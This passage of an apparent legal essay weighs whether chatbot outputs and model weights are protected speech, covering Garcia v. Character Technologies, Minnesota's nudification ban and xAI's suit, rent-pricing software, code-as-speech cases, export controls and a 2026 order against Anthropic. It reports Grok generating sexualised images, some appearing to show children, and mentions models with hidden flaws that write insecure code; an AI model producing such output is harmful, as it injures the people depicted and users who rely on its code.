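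The argument made by Atkinson and colleagues is awkward for companies, which want outputs to count as their speech when a state tries to regulate them but not when an output injures someone. It works less well for refusals and other behaviour that developers choose deliberately. Atkinson and colleagues concede that the First Amendment may protect an output when a developer directs a model towards it, and developers now direct much of what models say on sensitive subjects. Some of their supporting claims are also out of date, notably that generative AI cannot make significant innovations, but the legal argument does not depend on them.

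The line between producing an output and using it is harder to defend. A state can regulate cloth factories for safety without infringing anyone's right to protest, but a ban on black cloth meant to stop people from wearing armbands would target the protest itself, for the reason Kennedy gave about ink. A ban on chatbot answers about abortion would likewise target what people might learn and say, even though it applied before any user had said anything.

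Atkinson and colleagues make some allowance for this by asking whether a law improperly targets the speech that people go on to make with an output. They suggest a weak version of intermediate scrutiny for limits on outputs that affect such speech, a position fairly close to Salib's. The dispute over most chatbot rules is therefore between strict scrutiny and a milder test, and few of these writers would leave everything to rational-basis review.

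The paper has little on *Sorrell*. It states that the First Amendment does not protect the "mere transmission of information" and warns that governments would otherwise face endless litigation, a fear Justice Breyer also expressed in his 2011 dissent. But it does not address Justice Kennedy's contrary statement, in the majority opinion, that creating and disseminating information is speech. A better argument would be that Kennedy was describing information that people create and share.

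### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her teenage son took his own life. He had been talking to a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia relied on ordinary liability law, including the rules on defective products, rather than a statute on AI. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot's words were protected speech. The company based this argument on users' right to receive information, regardless of whether it or the chatbot had speech rights.

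In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but said it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she was not prepared at that stage to hold that they were. She drew on Barrett's question about human choice. She also allowed the product claims where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

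Barthold calls this ruling wrong "in the teeth of law and logic" and objects that books are products too. His objection is strong against a claim that the chatbot's message was the defect, but much weaker against a complaint about missing age checks, which a court could assess without deciding what a chatbot may say. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. It does not bind other judges, and it is not a holding that chatbot outputs are never speech, because Conway declined to decide that question at an early stage.

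### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's HF 1606 raises a free-speech question about images. It forbids companies to let users generate a realistic image of an identifiable person showing an intimate body part that the original photograph did not show. The state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows this, and victims can sue for damages. According to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 197 legislators voted for the law and one voted against it. The office cites an estimate that xAI's model Grok generated about three million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, in the 11 days after xAI launched an image-editing feature.

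xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the law restricts images because of their content and covers far too much. The statute has no exception for consent or for artistic, medical or political value, and a company can be liable without knowing what a user has made. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) gives the example of a woman who uploads a photograph of herself in a sundress and asks Grok to put her in a bikini. Since the law borrows a definition of "intimate parts" that includes the inner thigh, the result could be illegal.

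In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that xAI does not speak when it supplies an image tool. xAI's own complaint describes the results as images that "users create". The state also argues that xAI cannot easily defend those users' rights because it says it bans them from making nudified images. The state adds that the law is content-neutral because it regulates a function of the software, and that any burden on speech is incidental because people can still use their own skill to make similar pictures in an ordinary image editor.

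Minnesota is right that xAI's description of its product is hard to reconcile with a claim to editorial control. Its argument that the law is not content-based is much weaker. Whether an image breaks the law depends on what the image shows, and Kennedy treated Vermont's law as content-based for a comparable reason. The law also leaves out handmade images, which invites the objection that the state allows some people to create what it forbids others to create. Minnesota answers that automated tools do the damage at a speed and scale that no artist could match. That is plausible, but it bears on whether the restriction is justified, not on whether it is content-based.

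The state would do better to argue that the law is justified despite restricting content. Child sexual abuse material and obscenity have no First Amendment protection, and even xAI accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images of others without consent. The state would have more difficulty showing that the law is narrowly tailored to that interest. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld a law against sharing real intimate images, partly because the law required intent and lack of consent and made exceptions for protected uses. HF 1606 lacks those safeguards and would be much easier to defend if it had a consent exception and a fault requirement.

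*Sorrell* plays little part in this dispute, and Minnesota's brief does not rely on it. According to the brief, xAI claims protection for tools of speech by citing precedents that include *Minneapolis Star* (1983), about a Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper. Kennedy also cited that case in *Sorrell*, so xAI can make a similar argument without relying on *Sorrell* itself.

No court has yet decided the merits. The trial judge refused a temporary order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction in September, and Techdirt reports that the judge based the second refusal on xAI's delay in suing. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, blocked enforcement while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI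 Appeals* (2026) describes the order as a single sentence without reasons, so there is little in it to show how the judges view AI images.

Kosseff (2026) expects in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. *Smith*, the bookseller case, is an obvious precedent for xAI to cite. If the judges decide the appeal on fault, they may not need to say whether the company or its users are the speakers.

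### Montana's rule on election images

The lack of a human speaker is a much smaller problem when a person chooses an AI image and sends it to voters. On 17 September 2026, in a dispute over a campaign mailing, a federal judge in Helena ruled that Montana could not enforce its law on AI-generated election images against a former state legislator and his political action committee (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*). The ruling protects those challengers but does not by itself stop the state from enforcing the law against others.

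Even Atkinson and colleagues would treat a mailing like this as speech, because a person uses the image to say something. The case therefore falls under the established law on political speech, which gets the strongest protection, and a challenger does not need *Sorrell*. Fortune (2026) notes that a court blocked California's law on election deepfakes, while Minnesota's has so far survived. The Eighth Circuit affirmed the denial of an injunction against Minnesota's law, and the state now cites that decision to show that challengers must prove irreparable harm even in free-speech cases. That procedural success does not establish that such laws are valid.

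### Scores, prices and what firms do with them

An output can also be a number that a business acts on, such as a score for a job applicant or a price for a flat. The legal question is then whether the state is regulating the model's output or the firm's conduct. A New York bill, S7263, would forbid chatbots to give substantive advice that amounts to practising medicine, law or another licensed profession. That bill regulates output, and Barthold is probably right that a court would treat it as content-based. A law against rejecting applicants because of their race regulates conduct. It applies whether the employer used a model, a spreadsheet or instinct, and any effect on the model's output is incidental. Barthold accepts that a state may ban the use of a language model for racially discriminatory hiring.

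Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, fell between these examples. It required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, including hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the Act would force it to make Grok conform to the state's views on contested subjects. That argument is weak for an employer that uses a score to reject applicants, because the state can regulate the rejection. It is stronger for a developer that must change a general-purpose model's answers before anyone has used them to make a decision. The Act's definition of discrimination also excluded the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A challenger could compare that exception with the uses of prescription records that Vermont favoured, although Colorado could answer that it was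 distinguishing between ways of treating people, not between messages.

RealPage's suit against New York comes closest to the facts of *Sorrell*. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In October 2025, New York amended its antitrust law to cover software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, processes the data and recommends rents or lease terms. The state treats using such software as a way for landlords to agree not to compete. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that its recommendations are lawful speech and that the law applies even when the software uses only public data.

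Like IMS Health, RealPage gathers and analyses commercial facts, then sells the results to businesses to guide their decisions. The lack of a human speaker matters less here than with a chatbot, because the company designs and sells its software to give one kind of advice. Under the broad reading of *Sorrell*, a law that singles out recommendations about rent looks content-based.

New York can answer that Kennedy cited antitrust law, which bans some agreements even though people make them in words, as an example of an incidental burden on speech. A landlord who hands over private data and follows a recommendation based on competitors' private data is doing something close to what antitrust law has always forbidden, and the state can punish that coordination whatever the software recommends. The answer is less convincing when the software uses only public listings, because the landlords then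 exchange no secrets. Unless they have agreed to follow the recommendations, New York is restricting advice based on facts that anyone could look up.

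## Rules on publishing and exporting model weights

Model weights are the hardest case for the argument from *Sorrell* because they are information in a weaker sense than a rent recommendation, which a landlord can read. They are data, like Vermont's prescription records, but they consist of billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and people use them by running them on a computer.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Nobody can recall weights after publication, so a government that wants to control them has to act beforehand. Rules that stop people from publishing are especially hard to justify under free-speech law.

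### The code-as-speech cases

Opponents of limits on open weights usually start with three cases about computer code, all older than *Sorrell*. In the 1990s the US government controlled exports of encryption software. The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, share an encryption program called Snuffle or an academic paper describing it.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts the lawsuit that followed. The trial court held that Snuffle's source code, the version that programmers write and read, was speech in the same way as mathematical or musical notation. It took the same view of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed about source code, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas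 to one another, but expressly left object code out of its ruling. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so the best-known authority for the slogan "code is speech" has no legal force. The government let Bernstein post his work before the rehearing took place.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did and affected expression only incidentally.

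These courts did not settle how much function it takes to outweigh expression, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the point. Rozenshtein quotes an objection to *Junger* by another law professor, Orin Kerr. Kerr argues that if a thing were speech because it taught people about itself, everything would be speech. A padlock, for example, is an excellent way to teach someone how it works.

### Whether weights are speech

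Rozenshtein argues from the code cases that weights generally fall outside the First Amendment:

1. The First Amendment protects code only where its role in communicating ideas outweighs its role in making a machine do something.
2. People use weights mainly to make a machine turn inputs into outputs.
3. Not even a skilled engineer can understand a model by reading its weights.

He compares a few lines of Python that define a toy model, which anyone with basic training can follow, with the table of numbers that makes up the model's weights.

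Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein then argued in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that model weights fail a test the Supreme Court has used for expressive conduct. The test is whether someone meant to convey a particular message and whether an audience would probably understand it. In their view, weights fail because an automated process, not a person, writes them, and no person can read them.

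Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, reached the opposite conclusion (Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*). His argument covers only language models:

1. An AI system's algorithms are instructions, but its weights are data on which those instructions operate.
2. A language model's weights encode a body of human speech.
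3. People decide what goes into that body of speech and how much each part counts, which is editorial judgment of the kind the Supreme Court protected in *Moody*.
4. A law on creating or distributing the weights is therefore a law on speech itself and must pass strict scrutiny.

Paradis answers the readability objection by noting that nearly all electronic speech, such as the marks on a CD or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable, is unreadable in its raw form. He concedes that weights are far more abstract than a compressed file and don't convey distinct ideas as a sentence does, but he sees no precedent that makes this matter. Courts protect instrumental music even though it has no literal meaning. He adds that weights carry a point of view, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC.

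The comparison with a CD shows that unreadable data can be speech, but it doesn't show that weights are. A CD reproduces a song that somebody recorded, whereas weights produce different and often contradictory texts depending on what the user asks. A product also doesn't become speech just because its maker derived it from speech. An email spam filter encodes statistical patterns from emails people wrote, and a rule on spam filters is not a rule on those emails. The editorial argument has a further problem because an editor shows the selection to an audience, but xAI has gone to court to avoid even summarising its training data.

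The last step of Paradis's argument is the weakest. Even if weights are speech, strict scrutiny does not follow automatically, because courts normally apply intermediate scrutiny to rules that do not depend on content. A limit based on a model's size, for example, is the same whether its developer trained it on Fox or MSNBC.

*Hurley*, the St Patrick's Day parade case, weakens the argument that weights must convey a particular message to be protected as speech. The Supreme Court said there that protection does not require a "narrow, succinctly articulable message". The claim that no human writes weights also understates how deliberately developers shape them.

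Rozenshtein concedes that a government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because its object code is unprotected, since players have a right to the game. This concession may matter more than either of the previous points, because users might likewise have a right to run a model, and a ban on distributing weights could infringe it. He replies that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. That is true, but a researcher who needs to modify a model, or a clinic that cannot send records to an outside company, may have no real substitute for the weights.

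Later writers have mostly sided with Rozenshtein. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, call weights "predominantly functional", treat sharing them as conduct, and consider listeners' rights only for a model's outputs. Under the code cases, training algorithms have a better claim to protection than weights do, because engineers write them in ordinary programming languages and discuss them with one another. Paradis thinks weights have the better claim because, in his view, most algorithms merely tell a machine how to do something. His ranking fits poorly with *Bernstein* and *Junger*, where the protected material was an algorithm in source code. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), written for a federal inquiry into open models, argues more broadly that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both publishing and using such models.

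### Whether *Sorrell* reaches weights

None of the three main articles mentions *Sorrell*. This leaves a gap in the article by Rozenshtein and his co-authors, because Kennedy's sentence about information in *Sorrell* is an obvious reply to anyone who says that data is not speech. Paradis calls weights data, so he had more reason to cite *Sorrell*, but he relied on *Moody* instead.

The omission probably does little harm to his argument. Kennedy was writing about facts that one person passes to another. A drug-company representative could read a report and learn what a doctor prescribed, but someone who downloads model weights learns almost nothing from the numbers. To apply Kennedy's sentence to weights, a court would have to hold that information is speech even when it informs no reader.

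One reasonable counterargument is that a seismograph's raw output is also useless to most people until a computer processes it, yet a ban on publishing earthquake readings would plainly raise a free-speech problem. But the readings record ground movement, and people process them to learn about it, whereas people mostly run weights to get something done. Researchers who study weights to learn how a model works are closer to the seismologist and would have the best claim under *Sorrell*.

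The ink comparison is a stronger argument for open-weight developers, as it is for outputs. If a state let universities publish weights but barred a company whose models it considered politically biased from doing so, the company could rely on *Sorrell* even if weights were a mere commodity.

### Licences, bans and export controls

If weights are speech, a duty to get permission before publishing them is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In the nearest contrary example, *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal trial judge blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order.

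A licensing system for speech can be constitutional if it has the right safeguards. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about film censorship, requires the licensing body to decide promptly, justify any refusal and allow quick court review. The Supreme Court demanded less of a content-neutral permit system for park events in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime anyway. This is sensible, because the safeguards add little burden for a regulator, and a system without them might be struck down if a court later decided that weights are speech.

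How a rule fares under the three questions from *Sorrell* depends largely on what triggers it. Suppose Congress required a licence to publish any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule would target a technology, and its trigger would not depend on the content of the model's output. But only a few companies train models that large, and in *Minneapolis Star* the Supreme Court objected to an ink and paper tax partly because it fell on a handful of newspapers. Congress could answer that the largest models pose special risks, though training compute is only a rough measure of danger, so the licence requirement would cover some harmless models and miss smaller dangerous ones. The rule would probably survive intermediate scrutiny if officials had to grant licences under clear standards, but it would be vulnerable if they could refuse for any reason.

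A ban on publishing weights with a named dangerous capability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, fits its purpose much better. California came close to such a rule with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill required developers of very large models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded capabilities that could cause mass casualties or to take precautions against misuse. Salib and colleagues note that a developer probably could not take those precautions after releasing the weights. They argue that the bill regulated what weights do and therefore needed to survive only intermediate scrutiny, but that courts should strike down a version with deliberately impossible safety standards.

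Unlike a compute trigger, this kind of ban depends on what the model can say if the dangerous capability is writing instructions, so a court could call it content-based. The government would still have a fair chance under strict scrutiny, because preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court even let Congress stop Americans from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. The government would have a far weaker case for banning models capable of producing "misinformation."

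Because anyone can download a file from a public website, a control on sending model weights abroad also stops their developer from publishing them to Americans. It can therefore raise a First Amendment problem, even though export controls look like ordinary trade regulation and foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights. Bernstein faced the same problem with Snuffle. Current export rules largely avoid this problem by exempting published software. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog traces the exemption to "First Amendment values of free access to information". The forum post *The Open Weight Paradox* describes the exemption as a gap that lets developers post openly what the rules otherwise restrict, and predicts that the code-as-speech cases will make the gap hard to close. Regulators who can't restrict published weights may have to control something else. Khawam (2026),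 in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The government's most aggressive use of export controls on AI so far concerned closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began returning on 1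 July.

Anthropic had never published either model's weights. The order restricted access to a service, so the dispute over whether weights are speech is mostly irrelevant to it. Users, many of them Americans, have the better free-speech argument because they lost a source of information. Foreign nationals living in the United States also have First Amendment rights, and a rule that excludes them by nationality raises the second question from *Sorrell*, about singling people out. The order also weakens Rozenshtein's suggestion that users can turn to the cloud, because the government cut off cloud access too.

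Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models and employs developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), its main claim was that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers under export-control and emergency-powers law. A judge who agreed would have no reason to consider the First Amendment. The government withdrew the restrictions a week after Legion sued.

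The order may matter more for its effect on later releases. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration has not published the framework. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls it "a licensing system in disguise", and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes it as voluntary "in name only".

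Calling the framework voluntary would not protect it from a free-speech challenge. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission "advised" distributors that certain books were objectionable, and the Supreme Court struck down the arrangement because the advice carried an implied threat. A developer could compare the framework to that commission, and unpublished standards would help the developer's case. The developer would first have to show that the government is restricting speech, which is easier to show for a model's answers than for its weights.

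A company can also bring a free-speech claim that does not depend on whether weights count as speech, by arguing that officials punished it for what it said. The digital-rights group EFF and its allies make this argument in a court brief about the Pentagon's separate actions against Anthropic. They argue that the administration wanted to punish an uncooperative company and was not acting on legitimate national security concerns.

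### National security and *TikTok v. Garland*

The government will usually defend a rule on weights by citing national security, a justification the Supreme Court accepted in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The Court unanimously upheld the law. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, found the law content-neutral as applied to TikTok, and used intermediate scrutiny. It held that the government's concern that China could collect sensitive data on some 170 million American users was enough to justify the law, and it gave considerable weight to the government's judgment about that risk.

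A court could likewise assume that weights are speech and still uphold the rule. The decision also limits how much a challenger can rely on *Sorrell*. The law was clearly speaker-based, since it named TikTok, but the Court thought the app's size and its exposure to Chinese control justified the special treatment. Vermont had no comparable reason for singling out drug companies.

However, the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and Congress had acted on an extensive record. The Cato Institute says the government justified its June order against Anthropic with verbal evidence and no report of an expert-led evaluation. Judges can't defer to an official assessment of danger if the government hasn't made one.

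The reasoning that saved the TikTok law also largely fails to cover Chinese open-weight models, because someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer need not send any data to China. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, observes that officials considering limits on such models in July used nearly the same arguments as supporters of the TikTok ban. The government could instead point to hidden flaws that make a model write insecure code, which is a security problem regardless of the model's political content. If it argued that Chinese models spread propaganda, it would be objecting to their message. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Supreme Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, and a rule aimed at propaganda would almost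 certainly fall outside it.
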